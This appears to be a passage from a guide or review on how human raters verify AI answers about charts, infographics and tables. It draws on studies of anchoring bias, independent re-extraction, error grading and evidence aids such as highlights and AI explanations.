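| Small print | "Percentages are from a staff survey with 1,100 replies" |

A model answers that 35% work from home at least one day a week. That figure is printed on the infographic, so the rater has to find "35%" and check that the caption belongs to it. On a crowded image, the number nearest a caption may belong to something else. Li and colleagues show an infographic of prices by country for which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may give Egypt's price as $1.20, the nearby price for Bangladesh, instead of $1.48.

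They also wrote 1,266 questions that depend on matching elements this way. GPT-5.6 Sol got 81.4% right from the image alone, and 91.6% when it also received a description of the elements, their text and how they were grouped. The newer GPT-6 Astra got 95.9% and 97.6%, though it had generated most of the questions. The grouping may account for only a small part of the improvement. For a smaller model, adding the text that contained digits raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while removing the relationships between elements lowered it by 1.3.

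The answer also says that the North office has 690 employees. No number is printed on the bar, so the rater has to estimate it:

1. Confirm which axis the bar uses and that the gridlines are evenly spaced in value.
2. Find the gridlines just below and above the top of the bar. Here they are 600 and 800.
3. Measure how far up the gap the bar reaches. If the gridlines are 80 pixels apart and the bar ends 36 pixels above the lower one, it reaches 36 ÷ 80 = 0.45 of the way.
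4. Multiply by the gap and add the lower value: 600 + 0.45 × 200 = 690.

A rater working by eye might place the top of the bar to within a tenth of a gap, or 20 employees either way, so the estimate runs from 670 to 710. That range is compatible with a claim of 700 but not 750. If the answer gives 693, the rater can't confirm the last digit from the chart.

The margin is the same for every bar on this axis, so it matters more for short ones. Twenty employees is 3% of a bar at 690 but 33% of a bar at 60. The 5% tolerance commonly used for chart answers would allow an error of only three employees on the short bar, which is less than most people could see. A tolerance set as a fraction of the gap between gridlines fits the task better.

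If the answer subtracts one estimated bar from another, the margins add up to 40. To check only which office is larger, the rater can compare the tops of the bars without estimating their values. But the heights can mislead about how much larger it is if the axis doesn't start at zero. Suppose the South office has 460 employees, the North office has 1.5 times as many, and the axis starts at 400. The North bar would be almost five times as tall as the South bar.

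The rater can check the bar readings against the total of 2,400 printed in the headline. Readings of 690, 1,250 and 460 add up to that total. Reading every bar one gridline too high would give 3,000.

The third claim is that 150 employees cycle to work. The rater counts the bicycles and multiplies by the value in the key, which gives 7.5 × 20 = 150. Because each bicycle stands for 20 employees, leaving out the half bicycle gives 140, and counting the one in the key as well gives 170. It helps to decide first which icons are data and which are decoration, and then to mark each one while counting. Regions on a map are also easy to miscount, because small ones can be missed and two shades may look alike.

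The fourth claim, that 504 women at the company work from home at least one day a week, combines several panels and wrongly applies survey percentages to all 2,400 employees. According to the small print, the percentages describe only the 1,100 people who answered the survey. About 385 of them work from home, and about 231 of those are women, or between about 226 and 236 allowing for rounding in the two percentages. The model's arithmetic is correct (2,400 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 504), and it avoided the common mistake of taking 60% of all employees, which gives 1,440.

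The figure of 504 therefore depends on the assumption that the other 1,300 employees are like those who replied. The infographic doesn't show whether that is true, so the rater should mark the claim as unsupported. The same note also affects the first claim if the answer says "35% of employees" instead of "35% of those who replied". Evidence can also be spread across separate images, and *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a set of questions about Vietnamese infographics, includes some that need at least two.

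### How InfographicVQA was built

The best-known measure of how well people read infographics is *InfographicVQA*, by Mathew, Bagal and colleagues (2021). They downloaded images from the web and collected 30,035 questions about 5,485 of them. They first tried a crowdsourcing platform, but more than 40% of the questions and answers were faulty, partly because workers found the written rules hard to follow. They then trained applicants in a 90-minute online session, tested them with a quiz and hired 13. Workers who were unsure about an image could post a screenshot with a question and work on other images until they had a reply.

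One worker wrote questions and answers for each image. For the validation and test sets, a second worker, who could not see the first answers, answered the same questions or marked them as impossible to answer. Mathew and colleagues removed the 1.9% of questions that workers marked as impossible, and kept both answers as correct where the two differed.

The second worker also recorded what each question needed:

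- the evidence could be text, a figure, a table or list, a map, or something about the layout or appearance, such as the colour of a hat;
- the operation could be counting, arithmetic or sorting, although many questions needed none of these.

For example, finding how many companies have more than 10,000 delivery workers means checking every company in the panel. The answer is two. Evidence categories such as figure and table can overlap, and the annotators sometimes had trouble choosing between them. They labelled the evidence for this question as a figure, but it looks so much like a table that either label would do.

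In nearly 70% of the validation and test questions, the answer is a single stretch of text printed on the image, but the OCR output contained the answer as an unbroken run of whole words for only 57% of the test questions. A likely cause is that the OCR output ran from left to right across neighbouring panels and mixed up their text. Misread characters probably explain little of the shortfall, because the text on infographics is usually clean. Even a successful search may be misleading, because the most common answer in the dataset is "3", which can easily appear in an unrelated panel.

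### Why a score of 0.98 says little about checking

Two volunteers answered the 3,288 test questions, one person per question. Their answers scored 0.980 on ANLS, which gives partial credit for nearly matching strings, and 95.70% matched a recorded answer exactly. Some of the roughly 140 others may differ only in wording.

These results show that people can usually find the answer to a clear question about an infographic, but not how often they notice a wrong answer, because the volunteers never had one to judge. One test question asks what percentage of workers are *not* working from home, and the infographic shows that 77% are. The volunteer correctly answered 23%, while one of the models that Mathew and colleagues tested answered 77%. A person who starts from the question has to notice the "not" and subtract, but a rater who starts from the model's answer can find "77%" in large type,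 next to words that match the question, and accept it.

The questions were also easier to settle than many claims in model answers. Workers had already removed questions they couldn't answer, and the rules allowed a calculated answer only if it was a number, so that it would be short and unique. A question about the value of an unlabelled bar often has no unique answer. A model may also write a paragraph with five claims, perhaps including a comparison that the question didn't ask for.

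The 95.70% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate only for a rater who answers a similar question before looking at the model's answer.

### An audit of 1,000 charts

Li and colleagues checked their software's reading of infographics for errors. The software had recorded the text, position, meaning and grouping of the elements in each chart. Two co-authors independently checked these records for 1,000 charts, half real and half computer-generated. They inspected each image for elements the software had missed, then examined every recorded element. A third co-author compared their findings with the image, settled disagreements and looked for mistakes both had missed.

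| What they checked | Errors | Items | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of text elements | 134 | 34,242 | 0.39% |
| Wording of text elements that contain digits | 27 | 21,856 | 0.12% |
| Description of what an element is or does | 3,053 | 99,010 | 3.08% |
| Group an element belongs to | 10 | 99,010 | 0.01% |

The first row includes the second. Errors of meaning were about eight times as common as errors in copying text. In one chart, the software had described 98 decorative dots as data. In four others, it had described 222 amounts of money, percentages or ratios as ranks. A model that counted those dots would give a confident total for something the chart doesn't measure. These examples show that one misunderstanding can produce many errors, so the 3,053 errors are not all separate mistakes.

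The low transcription error rates should be treated with some caution. The software took the text of the computer-generated charts directly from the files that produced them, so most of the errors probably came from the real charts. If all 134 errors did, and the real charts held half of the text, their error rate would be 0.78%. The software also reviewed and corrected its own output several times, which a model answering a single question may not do.

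The audit also doesn't give a detection rate for people. The reviewers could see the software's reading as they worked, and nobody had planted known errors to find out how many they would miss. Li and colleagues report the errors that remained after the third person's review, but not how many each reviewer found alone. Few rating projects could afford to have three people examine every element.

### Similar-looking errors, different consequences

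*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests parsers, which are programs that turn document pages into text and tables. It grades errors by how much they could mislead a reader, whereas an error count would give a misspelled label and a misplaced decimal point the same weight. The benchmark includes 1,025 charts, each with a full table of the correct data.

They use four grades. A critical error can mislead a reader and must lower an otherwise perfect score by at least 10 points out of 100. A major error leaves a visible gap and must lower the score by at least 5 points. A minor error preserves the meaning and lowers the score by between 1 and 25 points, while a harmless change of format doesn't affect it. For charts, they list 22 critical errors, 9 major errors, 3 minor errors and 14 harmless variations. The table gives examples.

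| Change to the chart data | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal point in the wrong place | 412.5 becomes 41.25 | Critical |
| Scale lost | 412.5 million becomes 412500000, with nothing to show the scale | Critical |
| Right-hand axis read as the left-hand one | Every value in the series is wrong by a factor of four | Critical |
| Every value read one gridline too high | | Critical |
| Values taken from the chart next to it | | Critical |
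| A whole series missing | | Major |
| A range instead of a value | 412.5 becomes 410–415 | Minor |
| Decimal comma | 412.5 becomes 412,5 | Harmless |
| Different scale, stated in the heading | 412.5 million becomes 0.4125 under "USD bn" | Harmless |

Both 41.25 and 412,5 differ from 412.5 only in punctuation, but 41.25 is ten times too small, while 412,5 is how many countries write the same number. Similarly, a parser can write −3.2 as (3.2) without changing its meaning, but dropping the minus sign turns a fall into a rise. A rater who compares strings by eye may reject the harmless changes and miss the serious errors.

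Mistakes with a secondary axis are especially hard to notice because the line's shape and the legend are still right, and every value seems to agree with the gridlines. Suppose a chart shows revenue on the left axis, from 0 to 400, and staff numbers on the right axis, from 0 to 100. A point halfway up the staff line means 50 people, but a model that uses the left axis will report 200. A rater who also uses the left axis will confirm the wrong number, even after measuring carefully.

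Rounding to the nearest gridline, such as reading 412.5 as 400, is wrong if the bar has a printed value but debatable if a reader has to estimate. Doulcet and colleagues leave such rounding out of the scoring and treat small reading errors the same way, but they count errors of 8% to 15% as critical.

Doulcet and colleagues set the grades by judging how each error could affect someone using the data, and they call the result "expert judgment, not a measurement". They did not measure how readers used the wrong figures. They then made single changes to correct outputs and had AI coding agents adjust the scoring software until its penalties fitted the grades. An early version of the table score, for example, treated a change from 35 to 3.5 as little more than rewording. The final chart score follows their grades much more closely than earlier measures do, but they tested it on the same kinds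 of change they had used to develop it. They also work for LlamaIndex, whose parser ranks first in the benchmark.

The scores still give a rough idea of where raters should expect trouble. Claude Opus 5.5, the best general-purpose model overall, scored 94.1 for tables and 74.1 for charts. Asking a model to judge how severe an error is may not help much. When Claude Haiku 5.5 chose between two faulty outputs, it picked the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons, although the test used only one page per error type.

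Fixed grades also can't reflect the question being asked. If the values of two neighbouring bars are swapped, a claim about their total is still true, but a claim about which is larger becomes false. Reading a bar 10% too high may not matter to someone who wants to know which office is the largest, but it does matter to someone ordering a desk for every employee.

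## How seeing the model's answer first changes the judgement

Raters usually see the model's answer from the start, so instead of asking "What was revenue in the six months to June 2025?" they ask "Was it $4,820 thousand?" The second question is quicker to answer but easier to get wrong.

### Confirming a value and extracting it again

In the invented half-year table, revenue is 4,820 for three months and 9,310 for six. A rater trying to confirm the model's answer of 4,820 looks for that number, finds it in the revenue row under a heading that includes 2025, and may stop checking.

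In independent re-extraction, a person who hasn't seen the model's answer takes the value from the document, and someone then compares the two. Here the person writes 9,310, and the mismatch reveals the error without anyone having to spot it. Typing data twice works the same way, but re-extraction also repeats the search for the value and the interpretation of the headings.

Both methods miss some errors. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 values wrong. If raters accept a quarter of the wrong values they see, an average of 2.5 errors remain. If people re-extract the values and make the same mistake as the model on one in 20 of those it got wrong, an average of 0.5 remain, provided that someone resolves every mismatch correctly.

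The advantage of re-extraction depends on people rarely repeating the model's mistakes. A smudged digit or a confusing heading can mislead both the model and a person. If the person repeated the model's mistake on a quarter of the wrong values, re-extraction would catch no more errors than confirming. Re-extraction also produces false alarms. If the person gets 8 of the other 90 values wrong, someone has to resolve 17 or 18 mismatches, including 8 where the model was right.

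### Why people accept a suggested value

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, take their explanations from survey research, where one person sorts written answers into categories and a second person checks the result with the first person's choice in view. They describe several reasons why the second person may accept a mistake:

- People try to save effort. Accepting a value takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right one.
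- People rely on mental shortcuts and first impressions. One such shortcut is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first value they see.
- People judge a suggestion partly by how they feel about its source. A run of correct answers at the start can build trust that carries over to later ones.
- People expect a system to be consistent, so they don't look for an isolated error among sensible answers.

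Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between annotators doesn't prove quality when they all saw the same suggestion. If three raters accept 4,820 as six-month revenue, they may all have done so because the model suggested it.

### Checking suggested emissions figures

To test these explanations, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw the same ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked each statement correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions.

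The researchers had written the suggestions, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work. Experts had already established the correct values. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight combinations, and randomly assigned each person to one combination.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Work after rejecting a value | Mark it incorrect, or also enter the correct value | 66% without the extra work, 68% with it |
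| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Pay | Fixed, or with a possible bonus | No meaningful difference |

The first three tables were part of the experiment, so Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven. Four of those had wrong suggestions and three had right ones, which gives these measures for each person:

- accuracy = suggestions judged correctly ÷ 7;
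- undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ 4;
- overcorrection = right suggestions rejected ÷ 3.

Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 43%, and rejecting every suggestion would have given 57%. Participants averaged about 67%, only about ten points better than rejecting everything.

People who had the extra work of entering the correct value rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the effort explanation predicts, but also more of the right ones. The two-point difference in accuracy was statistically significant in the simple comparison (p = 0.028) but disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent.

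Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people are rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. If 95 of 100 suggestions were right, rejecting fewer of those 95 could raise accuracy even if people accepted more of the five wrong ones. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those it rejects, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it.

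People who first saw three wrong AI suggestions judged the next seven about as well as people who first saw three right ones. This counts against the idea that a few early answers set a rater's level of trust. Participants may have judged each table on its own, or they may have arrived with opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change. Ten tables are too few to show what happens after hundreds of correct answers.

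Participants earned £1.95 for the task, and the most accurate 10% received a £0.75 bonus. The bonus averaged 7.5 pence per person, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a larger or more attainable reward.

**Attitudes to AI.** A week or more before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, although they also rejected more right ones. Scepticism still predicted accuracy in the regression. However, the researchers measured attitudes instead of assigning them, so sceptical people may have done better for another reason, such as being more careful. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

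The type of error mattered far more than anything the experiment varied.

| Suggested value | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with a slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong, taken from the cell for another year or scope | About 77% |
| Wrong under the definitions supplied with the task | 31% |
| Right, but only a reader who knew two ways of reporting Scope 2 could tell | 21% |

The second row shows that people missed about 23% of errors similar to the column error in the invented table, even though the right table was already on screen. The experiment didn't measure how often people miss sign errors, because emissions tables contain no losses in brackets.

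The last row comes from a single BlackBerry table, where nearly four in five people rejected a correct value. Re-extracting the value probably wouldn't have helped them, because someone who doesn't know which Scope 2 figure to use may extract the wrong one too.

Participants spent as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so errors didn't usually slow them down. In the regression, people who took longer overall accepted fewer wrong values but rejected more correct ones.

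The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much seeing a value first changed people's judgement, or whether they would have done better extracting the values themselves. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than most raters see, and people may be less alert when errors are rare.

### What a second extraction removes

Researchers who combine the results of medical studies face a similar choice when they copy numbers from published papers. A second person can check the copied values, or two people can extract the values independently and compare them.

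*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the second method with 100 postgraduate students in medicine and health sciences. Each student worked through reports of ten drug trials and ten trials of wrist fracture surgery, with the two sets in random order. From each report, they extracted the size of two patient groups and the number of patients in each group who had a particular complication. The students then formed 43 pairs, compared their entries and discussed any differences until they agreed.

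The researchers counted any difference between the student's number and the one in the paper as an error, with one exception. Trials can count patients by the treatment they were assigned or by the treatment they completed, and it was not an error if the student used one count and the paper used the other.

| | Before comparing | After comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers, drug trials | 36.3% | 24.1% |
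| Wrong numbers, surgery trials | 34.1% | 20.8% |
| Reports with at least one wrong number, drug trials | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Reports with at least one wrong number, surgery trials | 59.9% | 39.5% |

Comparing entries removed only about a third of the wrong numbers, cutting the error rate across both sets from 35.2% to 22.4%. If the two students' errors had been independent, and every pair had chosen the right number when either student had it, the error rate would have been about 12% (0.352²). The actual rate was nearly twice that, so pairs must often have shared an error or settled on the wrong number, as with double entry.

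The improvement was also uneven. The share of reports with incorrect numbers fell from 52% to 30%, but the share in which students matched numbers to the wrong group rose from 10% to 13%, though this increase was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students focused on the numbers and overlooked which group each one belonged to.

The trial assigned the order of the papers at random, but every pair compared entries, so it had no control group for the comparison. The students were reading papers in a foreign language, which may have raised their error rates. In the journal version of the study, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the same rates and suggest that researchers consider a third extraction.

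Studies that directly compare independent extraction with checking by a second person find smaller differences. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2006 trial by Buscemi and colleagues, in which the error rate was 14.5% with two independent extractors and 17.7% with one extractor and a checker. In a later trial, which also tested a tool called the Data Abstraction Assistant, the corresponding rates were 15% and 16%.

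*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) gives the difference in the 2006 trial as 21.7%, which appears to be a relative figure, since the gap is 3.2 percentage points. It also reports that independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average and made little difference to the combined medical results.

These trials only modestly support re-extraction, and the first extractor was a person. A checker might trust an AI system more or less than a colleague, and the system's errors may be harder to notice.

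Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, reports error rates of 34–36% for one person working alone, 16–24% when a second person checks the work, and 14–16% for two independent extractors. These figures make checking look worse than the direct comparisons do. The 24% appears to come from the trial with postgraduates, whose pairs extracted the numbers independently rather than checking each other's work.

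### What counts as an extraction error

Error rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different things. Mathes and colleagues reviewed six studies, including these:

- One counted a trial as wrong if its recalculated effect differed from the published one by more than 0.1 on a standardised scale. It checked two trials from each of 27 combined analyses, and found at least one error in 63% of the analyses.
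- Another had a statistician look for any data error in published reviews, and half of the reviews contained one. About 23% of these were misinterpretations, such as confusing two measures of spread, but none of the errors changed a review's conclusions.
- A third compared two reviews with a third review of the same eight trials. Depending on the outcome and the review, the authors had selected a different figure in 8–42% of cases and copied a figure inaccurately in 8–17%.

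The last result is consistent with clinical data, where abstraction has higher error rates than typing, though eight trials are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

The evidence on whether experience reduces errors is mixed. One study in the review found total error rates of 24% to 26% whether people had little or substantial experience. But in the trial with postgraduates, students who had worked on a combined analysis before made an error in 53% of reports, compared with 68% for the other students.

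### One person checking an AI system

The most useful comparison for a rater would be between one person checking an AI system's values and two people extracting the values independently. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of this comparison. Participants will extract patient numbers from ten trial reports, and the main measure is the percentage they get right. The team planned to publish the results in 2026, but none seem to have appeared yet.

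*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest completed comparison, which was not described as randomised. It covered 9,341 items from 63 studies and ran two processes side by side in six ongoing medical reviews. In one, a person checked values that a version of Claude had extracted, and in the other, people did all the work.

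| | AI extraction with human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed information | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Information in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented information | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two methods produced nearly the same share of major errors, meaning errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected them. Most of the small overall advantage therefore came from less serious errors. Invented information was slightly more common with AI, even after a person had checked the output.

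Blinded adjudicators examined only the papers where the two extractions differed, so they may have missed errors that both methods shared. Classifying the errors also required judgement, and the Claude models are now old. The results show that checking AI output can work about as well as a human-only process, but they don't show how many of the model's errors the checkers missed.

A smaller experiment, in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, mainly provides evidence about speed. Two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks. Seeing an AI system's output cut their average time per task from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds, and they were right 85% of the time with the output and 80% when they worked alone. With only two participants, these differences may not hold for other people.

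In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) randomised whether 20 tasks, completed by five experienced reviewers, were done with or without an AI summary. The summary saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per paper, with uncertainty ranging from a 17.3-minute saving to a 1.5-minute loss. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, but one specialist had judged only whether the answers captured the papers' meaning. That is a much looser test than comparing individual numbers, so the trial provides little evidence about whether people notice a wrong digit.

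### What re-extraction costs

The main objection to re-extraction is that a person has to find every value again, which takes as long as doing the task without a model.

Confirming an AI's answers can still take most of the time needed to extract them unaided. In the experiment with two medical researchers, working from the AI output took 73% as long as extracting the values unaided. In Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison, the AI process took 67% as long as the human one. In one of their six reviews, the AI process was slower, with a median of 85 minutes per study compared with 60 for the human process.

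A rater also needs to make only one new extraction, because the model's answer serves as the second. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested two AI tools, Elicit and ChatGPT, as replacements for one of two human extractors. Measured against data that two people had extracted, 92% of the items Elicit returned were correct, and it found 92% of the items it should have found. For ChatGPT, the figures were 91% and 89%. A wrong item would still be noticed only if it differed from the human's extraction.

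Mathes and colleagues argue that two independent extractions are most useful for the results that determine a review's conclusions and less useful for background details, so it isn't necessary to re-extract everything. They cite similar advice from Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, and the US Institute of Medicine.

In the experiment with two researchers, confirming a claim took 83.3 seconds and extracting it took 113.9. At those speeds, raters who re-extracted one claim in five and confirmed the rest would average roughly 89 seconds per claim, about 7% more than if they confirmed every claim. Resolving mismatches would take additional time.

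Raters should choose which claims to re-extract based on how serious an error would be and how likely the model is to make one. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* found that AI and manual extraction agreed well on structured items but less well on complex ones that required interpretation. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, which concerns health economics, AI extraction was 73% accurate overall, and 25% of its cost values were incorrect. A rater with limited time should therefore re-extract a cost that supports the answer's main conclusion before re-extracting a background detail.

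If the difficulty lies in a definition, as in the BlackBerry table, the extra time is better spent on asking a specialist.

The order of work matters too. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently and consulted Claude's output only after they had finished. A rating tool could enforce this order by hiding the model's answer until the rater has entered a value.

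Hiding the model's answer from the checker is simple when the answer is a single number. For a longer answer, someone first has to turn its claims into neutral questions. For example, "The company lost $412,000 in the quarter" would become "What was operating income or loss for the three months to June 2025?" Asking "How large was the loss?" would still reveal that the company made a loss.

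## Showing the rater where the answer came from

A rating tool that shows the model's answer from the start can show some of the evidence as well. Suppose an answer about the invented half-year report gives revenue for the six months to June 2025 as $4,820 thousand, which is really the three-month figure. The tool could put any of these beside it:

| Aid | What the rater sees | What the rater still has to do |
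|---|---|---|
| Whole document | All 50 pages | Every step |
| Page number | "Page 12" | Find the table and the cell, then read the headings |
| Retrieved passages | Three extracts that share words with the answer | Pick the relevant one and decide whether anything is missing |
| Highlighted region | Page 12, with a box around 4,820 | Decide whether it is the right place, then read the headings |
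| Written explanation | "The income statement shows revenue of 4,820, which supports the answer" | Find the source and check it, though nothing prompts the rater to do so |

The aids lower in the table save more searching, and the explanation also suggests a verdict. Here that verdict is wrong.

### The full text, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of these aids. They recruited 162 people online to check answers about three news articles on endangered animals. Each article came with five answers, such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a language model write plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the right ones in format and level of detail.

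One group could open the whole article as a PDF. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer and its field label, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
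| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates follow from the first two rows if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones they rejected. Acceptance counts the right answers they accepted plus the wrong ones they accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers and leaves

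share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.30) ÷ 0.60.

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 40%.

Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but people with explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups. They were still about as confident in their own judgements as everyone else, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with the passages).

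Overall accuracy would be even more misleading when errors are rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the estimated rates stay the same. People with the whole article would miss about 13 wrong answers and reject 87 right ones, so they would judge 90% of the answers correctly. People with explanations would judge 95% correctly, because they would reject only 18 right answers, but they would miss 30 wrong ones. A project that tracked only overall accuracy would choose the explanations and let through more than twice as many errors.

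These explanations were unusually one-sided. The prompt asked the model to justify each answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants had read that "a different AI will check the answer", but the explanations often argued for the answer instead of checking it. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that gave both sides reduced this kind of over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

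Passages were a reasonable compromise for short facts such as a location, where the choice of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with passages were somewhat less accurate than people with the whole article, though the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also rejected more of these answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed. If raters could open the full document from the passages, they could look there for anything missing.

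Another weakness of passage retrieval, which matters for reports with repeated figures, is that it searches with the wording of the answer even when the answer is wrong. If an answer gives revenue from continuing operations as $9,310 thousand, a search for those words and digits may return the highlights page and the income statement but miss the note about the business sold in May.

The articles were short, clean and written for the general public. Someone checking a scanned annual report would save more time with an aid, but the aid would take its passages from OCR text that might contain errors.

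### Highlights on the page

PageGuide is a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and highlights its evidence on the page. Clicking a reference in the answer scrolls to the highlight. *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested the extension with 92 students. Each student judged eight answers, four with highlights and four without, and had up to three minutes for each. Every task had a right and a wrong version of the answer, and the researchers divided these versions between two groups of students.

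Half the tasks used a single dense page, such as a transit timetable or a long encyclopedia article. The median page had about 10,000 words and 26 images, and each question needed two pieces of evidence. In the other half, students checked the steps an AI agent had taken across several pages, and the highlighted version included annotated screenshots.

| Judged correctly | Without highlights | With highlights |
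|---|---|---|
| Answers about one dense page | 53% | 62% |
| Multi-page tasks | 76% | 88% |
| Right answers, all tasks | 71% | 86% |
| Wrong answers, all tasks | 60% | 70% |

Across all tasks, accuracy rose from 65% to 77% with highlights, a statistically significant improvement. The evidence is weaker for dense pages, which most resemble a rater's work. Accuracy on those pages was nine points higher with highlights, but each percentage is based on about 184 judgements, too few to rule out chance. Students without highlights did barely better than a coin toss, and those with highlights still got 38% wrong.

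The highlights did reduce searching. On dense pages, students scrolled 4.6 times per task instead of 6.0 and selected text 1.2 times instead of 4.2. Afterwards, 89% agreed that PageGuide made these answers easier to verify, but accuracy was only 62%, so how easy a check feels is a poor measure of how well people do it.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), found that highlights can make people worse at catching errors. Language models marked each fact they used from a question, and the matching phrase in their answer, in the same colour. The researchers randomly assigned 63 students to see answers with or without the colours, with the wording unchanged. Each student judged ten answers to arithmetic problems or questions about short texts, with two minutes at most for each. Half of the 120 answers in the pool were wrong.

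| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights raised people's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on right answers and lowered it by 17.4 on wrong ones. They would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers were right (17.4 ÷ (17.4 + 5.7)). Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help overall on real datasets, where models are usually right. But if 10 of 100 answers were wrong, highlights would cut the number of right answers people reject from about 19 to 14 and raise the number of wrong answers they accept from 2.8 to 4.5. Highlights are therefore a poor choice when the purpose of the check is to find errors.

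The Data Abstraction Assistant links each value in a data form to its place in the study report. In a trial published in 2019, 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles, using three methods on two articles each. The error rate was 17% when one person extracted the data with links and the other checked it, 16% when they did the same without links, and 15% when both extracted the data independently.

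The links did not reduce errors in the trial, and the difference between 17% and 16% could easily be chance. The method with links also took about 20 minutes longer per article than ordinary checking (95% interval 1 to 40 minutes), though it took 46 minutes less than independent extraction. The links do record where each value came from, which makes it easier for someone else to check the data later.

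### Why some aids help and others mislead

One likely reason for these differences is how much searching each task required. PageGuide's pages were long and the evidence was scattered, so people who couldn't find the evidence had little basis for judging the answer. The arithmetic problems and short texts in the 2025 experiment needed almost no searching. To find an error, students had to follow the reasoning, and the colours didn't help them do that.

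The medical reports were long enough that finding a number took time. But extracting clinical data also involves deciding which group, time point or measure a number belongs to. A link takes the checker to where the first person found the number, and the checker can then misread the heading in the same way. If the first person used the wrong table, the link takes the checker there too.

Whether the aid presents the answer as correct also matters. The CSIRO explanations did this openly. Matching colours can do it implicitly, because a phrase in the answer that has the same colour as a fact in the source looks as if someone has checked it. The three passages did not present the answer as correct, and people who saw them accepted the fewest answers.

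This can't be the whole explanation, because PageGuide's evidence also came with the model's answer, yet it helped people catch wrong answers. Evidence seems to help when it would let a reader see that the answer is wrong. If a highlight takes the rater to 4,820 in a table with "Three months" visible above it, the mistake in the example is easy to find. If the tool shows only a cropped image of the cell, the digits match and the rater can't see the mistake.

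None of these experiments varied both how hard the search was and how one-sided the aid was, and their participants and materials differed. Still, comparing them suggests that highlights will help raters most when they check copied numbers and quotations in long documents. Highlights should help less with checking scale, signs and calculations, because most of that work comes after the rater has found the cell.

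### How software chooses a region

A program can highlight parts of a web page by number because they are separate elements in the page's code. A scan is one picture, so software has to work out where in it the evidence is.

The most direct way to show the source is to have the model write its coordinates. The model gives the page number and four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, and the rating tool draws the box. The model produces these numbers the same way it produces words, so it can write a correct answer and then give coordinates for the wrong paragraph.

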